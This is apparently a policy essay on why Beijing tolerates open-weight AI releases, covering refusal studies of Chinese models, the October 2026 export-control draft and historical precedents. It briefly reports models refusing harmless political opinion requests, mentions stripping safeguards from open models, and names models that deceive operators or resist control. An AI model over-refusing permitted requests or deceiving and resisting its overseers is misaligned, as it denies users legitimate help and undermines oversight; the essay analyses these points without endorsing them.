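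Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in an invented city. They refused 60% of requests to organise and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They were more likely to refuse to organise people in support of the government (54%) than to write criticism of it (42%). American models refused much less often but showed the same tendencies, refusing 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere.

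The pattern that King, Pan and Roberts found in deleted posts reappears in models, but the models refused 42% of requests for mere opinion, which makes them far less permissive than the social media censors. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to sort the requests, three recognised 95% of the criticism as unrelated to organising, so they could tell the difference and still refused. Developers may be cautious because regulators can punish them for an answer that goes too far but are less likely to notice an unnecessary refusal. One of the four models, ByteDance's Doubao, is closed, and the experiment could not separate limits in the weights from filters on the servers.

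Comparing refusals also has limits. On a separate set of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for others. They tested only eight models, so this difference could easily have been chance.

Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) best explains why Beijing might tolerate models from which users can remove the restrictions. She argues that Chinese censorship is porous by design. The state frightens a small number of prominent people and floods the internet with distracting material. For everyone else it mostly relies on friction, making information slow or inconvenient to reach. Anyone with enough patience can get around the barriers, but most people don't bother, and many never notice that something is missing. The state thus avoids the resentment that a visible ban would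 cause, and the few who do get around the barriers stay separate from the wider public.

A private copy of an open-weight model fits this description closely. Most people in China will use a registered chatbot because it is easier, and those who would set up a modified model at home are mostly people who already get around the internet controls. For them, a model is one more source of forbidden information. On this reading, Beijing is accepting with AI what it accepted long ago with the internet, that a minority will get around the controls.

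The comparison is weaker in one respect, because friction from hardware falls without any decision by the state. Officials can keep controls on foreign websites in place, but small models improve and computers get cheaper each year. Roberts's account depends on most people not making the effort. If running a capable model became as easy as installing an app, the state would have to restrict the apps and the websites that distribute the model files, or rely on the platforms alone.

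## The view that permission will narrow as models grow more capable

Influence abroad, scarce chips, commercial rivalry and control of the platforms may explain why Beijing has let companies publish their models so far, but it could still block future releases. Some Western analysts and Chinese legal scholars expect limits as models improve. They think Beijing tolerates open weights only while Chinese models are too weak to threaten China and too far behind American ones to be worth keeping private.

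Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 leaves room for such limits. He called for openness in the first of four "views" on international AI development. Webster notes that in the second, Xi asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and that at the end of the speech he called for better safeguards against loss of control. Xi had already called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development in 2014, and China's regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that officials embrace open models but have not decided how to balance them against control.

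### The case for expecting limits

Officials who are unsure how dangerous a model is have reason to delay its release, because published weights cannot be recalled. Even Gu Lingyun, who values open weights for sovereignty, has raised this worry. Delay loses some downloads and goodwill, but the government can still allow the release later. The harm from a mistaken release also grows with each generation of models. The benefits probably don't grow as fast, since a country that already has the most downloaded models gains less from adding another.

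The relevant concern for a regulator is a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with published tools. As the Zhipu engineer quoted by Cheung and Wang argued, this risk is low for now because China is a follower, and the United States, the one country equipped to threaten it with such models, already has better ones. The risk could rise as hardware gets cheaper and more groups become able to run a model like Kimi K3. It could also rise if a Chinese lab took the lead, because publishing its model would then give American companies and intelligence agencies capabilities they lacked.

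A leading model is also a valuable asset. When a Chinese company publishes its best model today, foreign competitors get one somewhat weaker than those they can buy at home. If the company led the world, they would get the best model available and a design they could copy. The Chinese government, which stopped Meta from buying Manus, might well object to that even if it considered the model harmless.

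### Waiting for trouble to appear in America

Webster accepts that there should be some level of risk at which Beijing would step in, but expects it to come later than many people think. He doubts that dissidents with private models would trigger intervention, and considers cyberattacks more likely to do so. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after using it to find old flaws in widely used software. An openly published Chinese model that was as good at finding flaws could help criminals attack Chinese systems. Webster adds that China could face recriminations like those over Covid if people blamed such a model for a catastrophe elsewhere.

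But he gives two reasons why even this might not change Beijing's mind. China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by the United States, so a better hacking tool changes a problem it already has. The model was also only part of what made Mythos alarming, since Anthropic had a skilled security team and enormous computing capacity to use with it. An open release would create a new threat only if some attackers had the skill, computing capacity and motive to attack China and lacked only a better model, and Webster isn't sure any such attackers exist.

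Biological weapons are another possible trigger. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen might alarm the leadership. Officials could respond by ordering developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse requests for help making pathogens. Webster thinks officials might decide this was enough.

His most original argument is that China, as a fast follower, has less need to restrict releases in advance. Chinese experts told him that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. He puts the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind, which he describes as the consensus in Silicon Valley. Officials may believe that this gives them time to block an imminent release. They could also watch how Washington responds, require a specific fix and carry on publishing.

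The argument works best for dangers that come from the model itself, such as a system that deceives its operators or resists control. An American lab that builds such a system first may well reveal the problem. There is also now an official way to pass on a warning, because the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

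American experience is a less useful guide to the risk of misuse. The leading American models are closed, and their developers can monitor customers and cut them off, so American experience will not reveal how dangerous it is for someone to strip a model's safeguards and run it unmonitored. The first evidence of that would come from the most capable open-weight model, which is usually Chinese.

The warning time may also be shorter than six months. The lag on Raschka's index was 95 days for K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro. In that time, an American company would have to discover and disclose a problem, and Chinese officials would have to understand it and stop the next upload. They could not write a new regulation that quickly, so they would have to summon the Chinese developer or use an existing licensing procedure.

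### From a court roundtable to a draft list

Chinese scholars have discussed how to restrict the most dangerous models without closing the rest. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, and Zhang Huibin have all argued for regulating models according to their risk. Zhou led the drafting of a model law on AI, but it is an academic proposal that the legislature did not commission.

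In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held the roundtable where Gu spoke. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control there. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

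Huang Li, whose research has funding from a major state social science project, would go further with a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Any model that is good at programming can find some flaws in software, so a literal reading of the second criterion would probably bar most of the strong models that Chinese companies have already published.

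Neither proposal had official force, and a court roundtable has no authority over export policy. But by late July state media were explaining the idea of tiers to the general public. Cheung and Wang cite a 27 July explanation by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights the same day.

Officials were meanwhile talking privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, Reuters reported in July. "Overseas access" could include online access without the weights, as when a programmer in Germany pays Alibaba to use Qwen.

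The commerce ministry was already drafting its list of controlled technologies. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") dates the start to the first half of 2026. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions, told 玉渊谭天 that officials repeatedly adjusted the technical thresholds to keep up with the industry and adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

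### What is in force and what is proposed

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to the export catalogue and requires companies to register transfers of the proposed technologies in the meantime. Press reports often conflate the proposal with the registration requirement. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, including in 2020.

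The registration duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register transfers already under way, and each decides for itself whether its technology is listed.

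To register, the company gives the recipient's name, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These details suit a sale to one buyer much better than an upload that anyone can download. Registration is also less strict than licensing, since the announcement describes no procedure for approving or refusing an entry.

The proposed list covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require licences for 26. For large models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), gives three technical tests. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of them:

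- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world

A model of any size can also be controlled because of its training data. A model trained on China's "important data" would need a licence to be offered as a service, and one trained on "core data" could not leave the country. These terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021, which reserves "core" for data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and major public interests. A medical assistant with a few billion parameters could therefore face stricter treatment than K3 if its developer trained it on sensitive national health records.

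Agents have separate thresholds. The technology behind an agent would need a licence if, for example, the agent can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or can coordinate at least 60 agents at once to a set standard. The ban would cover agents that meet the performance threshold and are mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministries would also ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but only restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. This is milder than Huang Li's proposal, which would also stop developers from publishing models in the second category.

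### How open release is treated

The ministries would exempt technology already made public through open release or academic papers. For new releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised "automatic licensing" and other conveniences, so companies could basically export as soon as they filed. The business magazine Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that models published in the past fall outside the list and future ones can get an automatic licence.

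An automatic licence would still change the legal position. World Trade Organization import rules use the term for licences that the authorities grant in all cases, mostly to collect information. Before October, a Chinese company could publish a large model without asking the commerce ministry. Under the proposal, it would need an export licence to publish one that meets the tests, even if the ministry always granted it. The spokesperson's "basically" also leaves some room for exceptions, and the promise can hardly cover banned technologies, because nobody can get a licence to export those.

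The spokesperson said the rules would not cover access through an API, app or website, or small models installed on users' devices. They would be much narrower than the restrictions reported in July. Officials may have raised the broader restrictions to see how companies would react and then dropped them, or different parts of the government may have wanted different rules.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Baidu would therefore have to apply for an ordinary licence to install a closed model on a Saudi customer's machines, but would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights worldwide. This makes little sense if the main purpose is to keep dangerous models from the wrong people, since publication makes them available to everyone.

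It makes more sense as a response to Manus's move to Singapore and sale to Meta. 荣 thinks the case pushed Beijing to turn its objections into permanent rules, and quotes a Fudan University institute describing the company as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning it washed off its Chinese identity first. The registration rule for companies that come under a foreign owner fits Manus's sale exactly. State Council regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, cover the movement of companies and shares, while the catalogue lists the technology that companies may not take with them.

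The spokesperson also promised to make transfers within WAICO easier. Membership doesn't affect access to open models, but the catalogue would let Beijing offer closed technology to members and withhold it from others.

### Applying the tests to real models

| Model | Parameters | Meets a technical test? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, by size | Exempt, since its weights are public |
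| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes, by size | Text-only version exempt; the fuller version on Alibaba's cloud probably needs a licence |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Yes, by size | Needs a licence, since Baidu keeps it closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes, by rank, according to 荣 | Exempt, since its weights are public |
| A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters | 27 billion | No | Free to export, unless sensitive data went into its training |

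The size test would matter more for Chinese models than the compute test. A common estimate of training compute is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token and the six operations cover running the model forwards and correcting it backwards. A model with 800 billion active parameters, Liang's estimate for the largest, reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens, not far above the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. With 50 billion active, which is in the range he gave for Chinese models, it would take about 330 trillion tokens. Training after this first stage adds compute, so the real figures are somewhat lower, but a Chinese model could still have well over 2 trillion parameters in total without passing the compute test.

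By the same formula, Alibaba would have to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, even if all its parameters were active. The parameter limit is about 74 times the model's size. Most downloads and adaptations involve models closer in size to this one than to K3, so the draft would not affect the most widely used part of China's open-weight output.

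The ranking test is harder to predict. Measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro already vary widely, so officials would need to choose a ranking. It is also the only one of the three tests that a model can stop meeting without any change to the list. A model in the top ten in March may be fifteenth by September. If Beijing wanted companies to publish only older models, it could withdraw automatic licensing for models still in the top ten and let companies release them once they dropped out.

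None of these tests measures danger directly. A model with 2 trillion parameters may be no better at designing pathogens than one with 1 trillion, and a small specialised model might be more dangerous than either. Size, compute and rank are better guides to what a model cost and how much a competitor would want it. 荣 describes the listed technologies as "core national assets" (国家核心资产). The commerce ministry also cites safety, but its examples are malicious code and attacks on sensitive systems, which the list covers in separate entries.

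### What followed the announcement

DeepSeek and MiniMax went through the new procedure within a week. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October that both had registered and had completed open release and licensing for use abroad, but it didn't name the models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, translates the passage as saying that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese describes a formality that the companies completed, whereas the translation suggests an approval. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so the only source is an account that speaks for the state.

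If the report is right, it confirms that publishing weights counts as an export that must be registered, and suggests that registration is quick. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the duty took effect. The model was stronger than any earlier open-weight model, so the new procedure did not stop the kind of release that, under the narrowing theory, should worry Beijing most.

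Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed the same month. A closed model sold through an API needs no registration, so the announcement gave Alibaba a small extra reason not to publish the weights. But filling in a form is trivial for a company of that size.

Public comments closed on 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and the duty to register continues until the catalogue takes effect. The commerce ministry said it would keep adjusting the list and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, so even the final catalogue would be subject to change.

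### An open gate or a way to close it

State media present the catalogue as a set of clear boundaries within which companies can do business as usual. 玉渊谭天 notes that the ministry spent more words on what the rules would leave alone than on what they would control. The account also defends open weights on safety grounds, arguing that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets many more researchers and governments look for problems. A government preparing to end open release would be unlikely to have its commentators make that argument.

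Others read the same text as a restriction. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) expects Chinese AI companies that expand overseas to face more clearly defined limits. 玉渊谭天 itself says that the system will allow "targeted interception" (定向拦截), in which regulators identify and cut off transfers that endanger national security. The ministry could also make companies wait for a decision before publishing, rather than only file, merely by removing open release from the cases that qualify for automatic licensing.

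The solar entries in the same announcement suggest when China might narrow its permission for open models. China leads the world in solar manufacturing, and the ministries would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite solar modules, a promising new type. Companies that install or upgrade production lines abroad would need a licence if the technology meets the thresholds. A solar executive said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the aim was to open mature technologies fully while guarding advanced ones. The ministry's stated reason was the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft and defence. But the ministries propose to keep China's best technology at home in solar, where it leads, while allowing exports of its best AI models, where it is behind.

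The comparison isn't exact, because a solar company gains nothing when strangers abroad learn how its factory works, whereas DeepSeek gains reputation, testing and the use of other people's servers from releasing its weights. Those benefits would not disappear if a Chinese model took the lead, but they would have to outweigh the loss of a real advantage over American companies. China has not had to give up such an advantage so far.

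The draft probably keeps release easy for now while giving Beijing a quicker way to block a release later. China would need this if it plans to be a fast follower, waiting for an American accident and then acting within two or three months, because that leaves too little time to start drafting rules after the accident. With the catalogue in place, the ministry would already know which models are above the thresholds and which companies intend to publish them, and it could hold up a licence within days.

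This procedure would work only before a model is first uploaded, because a published model falls under the exemption. If Beijing became alarmed by something K3 can do, it could restrict K3's successors but not K3.

A refused or delayed licence for an open release would be the clearest evidence that permission is narrowing. A change in what companies publish would be weaker evidence, since they also close models to make money. If Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have the most to gain from openness, both withheld their largest models while publishing smaller ones, a quiet instruction from the ministry would be a more likely explanation than it was for Qwen4-Max.

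## What earlier cases of tolerated openness show

Beijing has not yet had to decide whether a Chinese company may publish a world-leading model, but it has made comparable decisions about other open technologies. The government still supports Linux and the open chip standard RISC-V, and in 2013 it unblocked the code-sharing site GitHub within days. But it also tightened control over microblogs, restricted exports of recommendation algorithms and banned cryptocurrency mining. Soviet leaders, by contrast, restricted the use of copying machines until 1989 and were slow to let citizens have personal computers.

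### Linux and the fear of foreign software

Linux is a free operating system whose source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) anyone may read, change and pass on. In August 1999 the Chinese Academy of Sciences created its own version, Red Flag Linux. Officials wanted an alternative to Microsoft's Windows, which ran on almost every personal computer in the country. Microsoft kept the Windows source code secret, and Searls writes in *Raising the Red Flag* that the government was uneasy about software it could not inspect. Penni, in *Raise the Red Flag Linux*, mentions a more specific worry about a flaw in Windows 98 that had let Microsoft collect information about users without their knowledge. Officials denied reports that they had banned Windows 2000 from government offices. But in December 2001 the city of Beijing rejected Microsoft and gave contracts to six local suppliers, including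 Red Flag.

Red Flag never earned more than 10 million yuan a year and went bankrupt in 2014, apparently because the government had cut its subsidies, the South China Morning Post reported. Home-grown operating systems had less than 1% of the Chinese market at the time.

Open-source software spread in China because companies found it useful. *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) reports that traditional industries adopted Linux after the 2008 financial crisis to cut costs, and that Android phones, which run on Linux, spread it further from 2011. By 2019, 87% of Chinese firms used open-source technology.

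American sanctions then gave the government a stronger reason to support open-source software. In May 2019 Huawei lost its licence to use Google's version of Android. Two months later developers in Iran lost access to GitHub, and Chinese programmers feared they might be next. Washington's export controls mostly exempted open-source code, so it was the foreign technology China was least likely to lose. The industry ministry still prepared for losing GitHub by choosing Gitee, a Chinese site, as the country's own alternative. The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, encouraged companies to "open up software source code, hardware designs, and application services".

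The Chinese government had little to fear from open-source software, since an operating system doesn't give its users a new audience. OSW's *Open code, closed system* (2025) lists two risks. Chinese technology could leak abroad, and a community that thrives on criticism conflicts with the party's desire for control. Neither risk led Beijing to change its policy.

The history of Linux in China supports a broad version of the scarcity explanation, in which a country turns to open technology because a rival can cut off the alternatives. It fits less well with the view that companies chose first and officials followed, since the state backed Linux before most Chinese companies cared about it. Companies did decide which open software succeeded, though, and they chose Android over Red Flag Linux.

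Linux differs from open weights in two ways that limit the comparison. Officials valued Linux partly because engineers can read its code and look for hidden functions. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, so a ministry that downloads a model gains independence from the supplier but learns much less about what the model will do. Linux was also mostly written by foreigners, so China gained software by tolerating it and gave away almost nothing.

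Chinese companies later published a lot of their own software. Arcesati and Meinhardt found that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei contributed more than 2,000 projects to GitHub in about two years. One of the best known is Baidu's PaddlePaddle, a toolkit for building AI systems, which trailed Google's TensorFlow by a factor of eight in a comparison of their GitHub pages. China therefore gave up no lead by publishing it, and the same has been true of open weights so far.

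### RISC-V

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic operations that software can run on it. Intel and Arm, a British company, control the most widely used ones. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without paying. RISC-V is a published standard rather than a finished chip, so a company can follow it and still keep its own processor design secret.

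China organised support for RISC-V as American controls tightened. The Shanghai government helped to set up an industry consortium in September 2018, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences started a second alliance two months later, according to the slides that accompany Arcesati and Meinhardt's article, *China’s Open-Source Tech Development*. In March 2025 Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting the first national guidance to promote RISC-V chips (Pan and Goh, *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say*). They included the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese government shifts focus from x86 and Arm CPUs*). That November a vice minister of industry, Xiong Jijun, called RISC-V a key path to self-reliance in AI chips, according to SESEC's *RISC-V Conference Highlights China’s Push for Global Open-Source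 Chip Leadership*. In April 2026 Xiong made the use of RISC-V in industry a priority for the five years to 2030 (China Policy, *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*).

The main danger to this policy came from Washington, where some members of Congress called in 2023 for limits on American companies' work on RISC-V with China. RISC-V International, the body that publishes the standard, had already moved its legal home to Switzerland. Shen (2026) reports in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* that in July 2026 Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning still described companies around the world as building a single ecosystem.

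RISC-V shows that Beijing will promote openness for the sake of independence when the political risk is close to zero, since an instruction set contains nothing for citizens to read and doesn't let anyone publish. RISC-V cannot show how much political risk Beijing would accept, so GitHub is a better test of that.

### GitHub in January 2013

Programmers use GitHub, an American website, to store code and work on it together. On about 18 January 2013 China's internet filter began to cut connections to parts of the site, according to GreatFire's *GitHub blocked in China*. By 21 January GitHub was completely inaccessible. Officials gave no reason. Many people suspected the cause was browser plug-ins hosted on the site that helped users buy train tickets, which the authorities were trying to regulate, as TechCentral.ie's *GitHub unblocked in China* reported.

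Programmers protested the blocking of GitHub. On the Tuesday night Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote on a microblog that the block would damage their competitiveness. Users forwarded his post more than 70,000 times in 15 hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *Programmers angry over blocking of GitHub code-sharing site*. By Wednesday GitHub was working again. China was then its fourth-largest source of visitors, according to The Next Web's *GitHub partially unblocked in China following public outcry from local developers* (2013).

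GitHub encrypts all its traffic, so China's censors can see that someone is connected to the site but not what they are reading. GreatFire, which campaigns against Chinese censorship, points out in *China, GitHub and the man-in-the-middle* that the authorities therefore had to either block the whole site or allow all of it. It concluded that GitHub might be too important to block.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The authorities never explained why they lifted the block, so the protest may have been only part of the reason. If they imposed the block to stop a ticket plug-in, they also gave up very little by lifting it.

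A few days later, on 25 January, someone started a petition on the White House website against the engineers who had built China's internet filter, with a link to a list of names on GitHub. A comment on the list gave what it said were the address and identity number of Fang Binxing, often called the father of the filter. The next evening someone intercepted Chinese users' connections to GitHub with a forged security certificate, which could have exposed passwords and shown who was reading the list. GreatFire suspects the engineers themselves but calls this pure speculation. The attack stopped after about an hour, and GitHub stayed open although the list was still there. The authorities evidently valued the site enough to tolerate some content they must have hated.

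Chinese authorities have since applied limits to domestic platforms. In 2022 Gitee announced that staff would manually review every new open-source project before making it public, and would temporarily hide existing projects for the same check. One programmer told the South China Morning Post (*Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*) that code files can also contain ordinary text, and that every Chinese platform has to review what it publishes.

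Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, when developers there could already use Alibaba's ModelScope instead. The comparison with GitHub suggests that Beijing tolerates an open foreign site as long as Chinese companies have no substitute for it. The Hugging Face case also shows that the government can let Chinese companies publish weights abroad while controlling where people in China download them.

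### Microblogs before and after 2013

Lee's protest spread on the kind of service that Beijing was about to restrict. Sina launched Weibo, China's leading microblog, in August 2009, soon after the authorities had blocked Twitter and Facebook. Weibo gave the government a domestic service that it could supervise, and users exposed corrupt local officials there, a benefit that theories of a freer press predict. A few hundred prominent users, known as "Big Vs" after the V on their verified accounts, also gained larger audiences than most newspapers had. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, Weibo users challenged the official account faster than censors could respond.

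The government began by extending real-name registration, under new rules that Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2013) reported in the same week that GitHub came back. In August 2013 the head of the state internet office, Lu Wei, summoned a group of Big Vs and gave them seven "bottom lines" for what they could post. Later that month Beijing police detained Charles Xue, an investor with some 12 million followers, on suspicion of soliciting prostitutes. In September state television showed Xue in detention, saying he regretted using his influence carelessly online. That month the country's highest court and prosecutors ruled that users could face up to three years in prison for a defamatory post that 500 people forwarded or 5,000 viewed. Lee's post defending GitHub was not defamatory, but it had been forwarded about 70,000 times.

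Official figures show that China had about 28 million fewer microblog users at the end of 2013 than a year earlier. Some of the decline was unrelated to politics, because people were moving to Tencent's messaging app WeChat. Weibo survived, and Sina listed it on Nasdaq in April 2014.

Beijing kept Weibo but removed the independent voices with the largest audiences. This supports the view that censorship depends on platforms and that officials care most about who can reach the public. It also shows that economic value offers limited protection, since the government was willing to damage the main product of Sina, a prominent company with foreign shareholders. Running a model privately has not so far given people an audience. If it did, the Weibo precedent would be a bad sign for open weights.

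### TikTok's algorithm and the export list

On 6 August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to take effect in 45 days. He wanted to force a sale of the app's American business. On 28 August China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of controlled technologies for the first time since 2008. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" among the additions. This describes the software that decides which video a TikTok user sees next, so ByteDance would now need a licence to include it in a sale. On 29 August the state news agency Xinhua quoted a trade professor who advised the company to consider suspending its negotiations.

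The law firm Han Kun, in *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System*, warned against reading too much into the timing. The ministries changed 53 items, from drones to crop breeding, and had begun consulting on the revision in 2018. These facts explain why a new list was due, but not why it appeared three weeks after Trump's order.

The procedure also gave Beijing more leverage than a simple refusal would have. According to Han Kun, a company had to apply before starting substantive negotiations, and officials then had up to 30 working days to decide. Even if ByteDance had applied the day the list came out, officials could have waited until October to answer, after Trump's deadline of 20 September. They could therefore delay a sale without formally blocking it. The American order never took full effect, and President Biden revoked it in June 2021. When the two governments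 agreed the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm.

Until August 2020, the Chinese state let companies take their recommendation software abroad. It intervened when the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's US business, which was built on ByteDance's world-leading recommendation algorithm. This is the only case here in which foreigners wanted a Chinese technology because it was the best available, though it was not a case of open release, since ByteDance had not published the algorithm.

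Later changes to the catalogue reflect a similar concern with Chinese strengths. According to the law firm Covington, a December 2023 revision cut it from 164 items to 134. In July 2025 the ministries added technology for making battery cathodes. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this addition as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in the field. The October 2026 draft would apply the same catalogue to large models, which is why it counts as a warning under the narrowing theory.

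### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin has no owner who can decide who takes part. In Bitcoin mining, computers around the world compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record and earns new coins. Miners with cheap electricity and many specialised machines have an advantage, and China had both. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining took place there in September 2019.

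Cryptocurrency mining brought the Chinese state some industrial activity, including buyers for surplus hydropower in Sichuan and a leading position in mining equipment. But the state feared that people would use cryptocurrency to evade its limits on moving money abroad, and that small investors would lose their savings. After Xi promised in September 2020 that China's carbon emissions would peak within ten years, the electricity used for mining became an embarrassment too.

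Chinese officials changed their minds about cryptocurrency mining more than once. In April 2019 the state planning agency put it on a draft list of industries to eliminate, but left it off the final list that November. Miners could reasonably conclude that the danger had passed. Then in May 2021, with prices near a record and several provinces struggling to meet energy targets, a State Council committee called for a crackdown. Local governments shut the mines within weeks, and in September the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. The planning agency justified the crackdown on mining by saying that it used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy.

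Beijing wanted blockchain, the shared record on which Bitcoin depends, without the feature that let anyone join. In the Five-Year Plan published two months before the crackdown, the government listed blockchain among the key industries of the digital economy, but it asked companies to focus on "alliance chains", which only approved members can run, and to improve supervision.

By July 2021 the Cambridge researchers could detect no Bitcoin mining in China. Some miners had only gone into hiding, and by early 2022 the country's estimated share was back to about a fifth. Many others had moved abroad, especially to the United States, which became the largest centre. Bitcoin kept running, since a state that bans an open system at home loses its own part in it but does not end it.

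China's treatment of cryptocurrency mining is the strongest precedent for the theory that permission will narrow. The state tolerated mining for about a decade and dropped one plan to end it, then ended it in a few weeks. The promise of automatic licences for open models, made alongside a draft list, is therefore weak evidence about what Beijing will do in two years. However, officials thought mining was nearly worthless, and they clearly do not think that about open models.

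### Soviet copying machines and computers

Soviet authorities feared samizdat, the forbidden texts that readers retyped with carbon paper and passed to friends. Photocopiers would have made this much easier, so institutions kept them in locked rooms supervised by security staff. Manuel Castells writes in *End of Millennium* (1998) that users needed two authorised signatures to copy a document, and three if it was not in Russian.

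Personal computers threatened the Soviet leadership's control over publishing, since anyone with a printer could become a publisher. But the leadership knew it needed computers, and in September 1985 it introduced a compulsory computer course in secondary schools. Many schools had no machines, so pupils learned to program on paper. The Interior Ministry gave up its controls on photocopiers only in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

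Historians disagree about how much damage the restrictions did, and they generally don't quantify it. Castells regards control of information as a central reason why the Soviet economy could not adapt to computing. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), instead attributes the failure of plans for a national computer network to ministries fighting one another over money and authority. The Soviet Union also faced a Western embargo on advanced computers and had chosen to copy older IBM designs, so it would probably have fallen behind even without the restrictions, though perhaps not as far.

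Lessons from the Soviet failure may not explain why Chinese leaders permit open technology. Xi reportedly told officials in late 2012 that the Soviet party fell because its ideals and convictions had wavered, which would be a reason to control ideas more tightly. China's record is consistent with both that lesson and the lesson that governments should permit open technology, since it gave the public computers and phones but kept control of the services on which people publish.

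### What separates the cases

| Case | Economic value | Threat to political control | Can the state reverse its permission? | Foreign rivalry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | High | Low | Partly; copies remain | High, with China behind | Lasted |
| RISC-V | Growing | Very low | Partly; the standard stays public | High, with China behind | Lasted |
| GitHub | High | Moderate | Yes, by blocking the site | Moderate | Lasted, with a reviewed domestic substitute |
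| Microblogs | Moderate | High | Yes, through the platforms | Low | Restricted in 2013 |
| Recommendation algorithms | High | Low | Only before a transfer | High, with China ahead | Export licence required from 2020 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Low, in officials' view | Moderate, through capital flight | Mostly; some miners hid | Low | Banned in 2021 |
| Soviet copiers and computers | High | High | Machines yes, copies no | High, with the Soviet Union behind | Refused until the late 1980s |
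| Open-weight models | High | Low so far | Only for future releases | High, with China behind | Permitted so far |

Openness lasted in China when it was useful, did not give critics a large audience, and helped the country catch up with a stronger rival. The state intervened when one of these conditions failed. Weibo gave critics a large audience, officials saw no use in cryptocurrency mining, and a forced sale of TikTok could have given its algorithm, a technology in which China led, to companies in a rival country. Open-weight models currently meet all three conditions.

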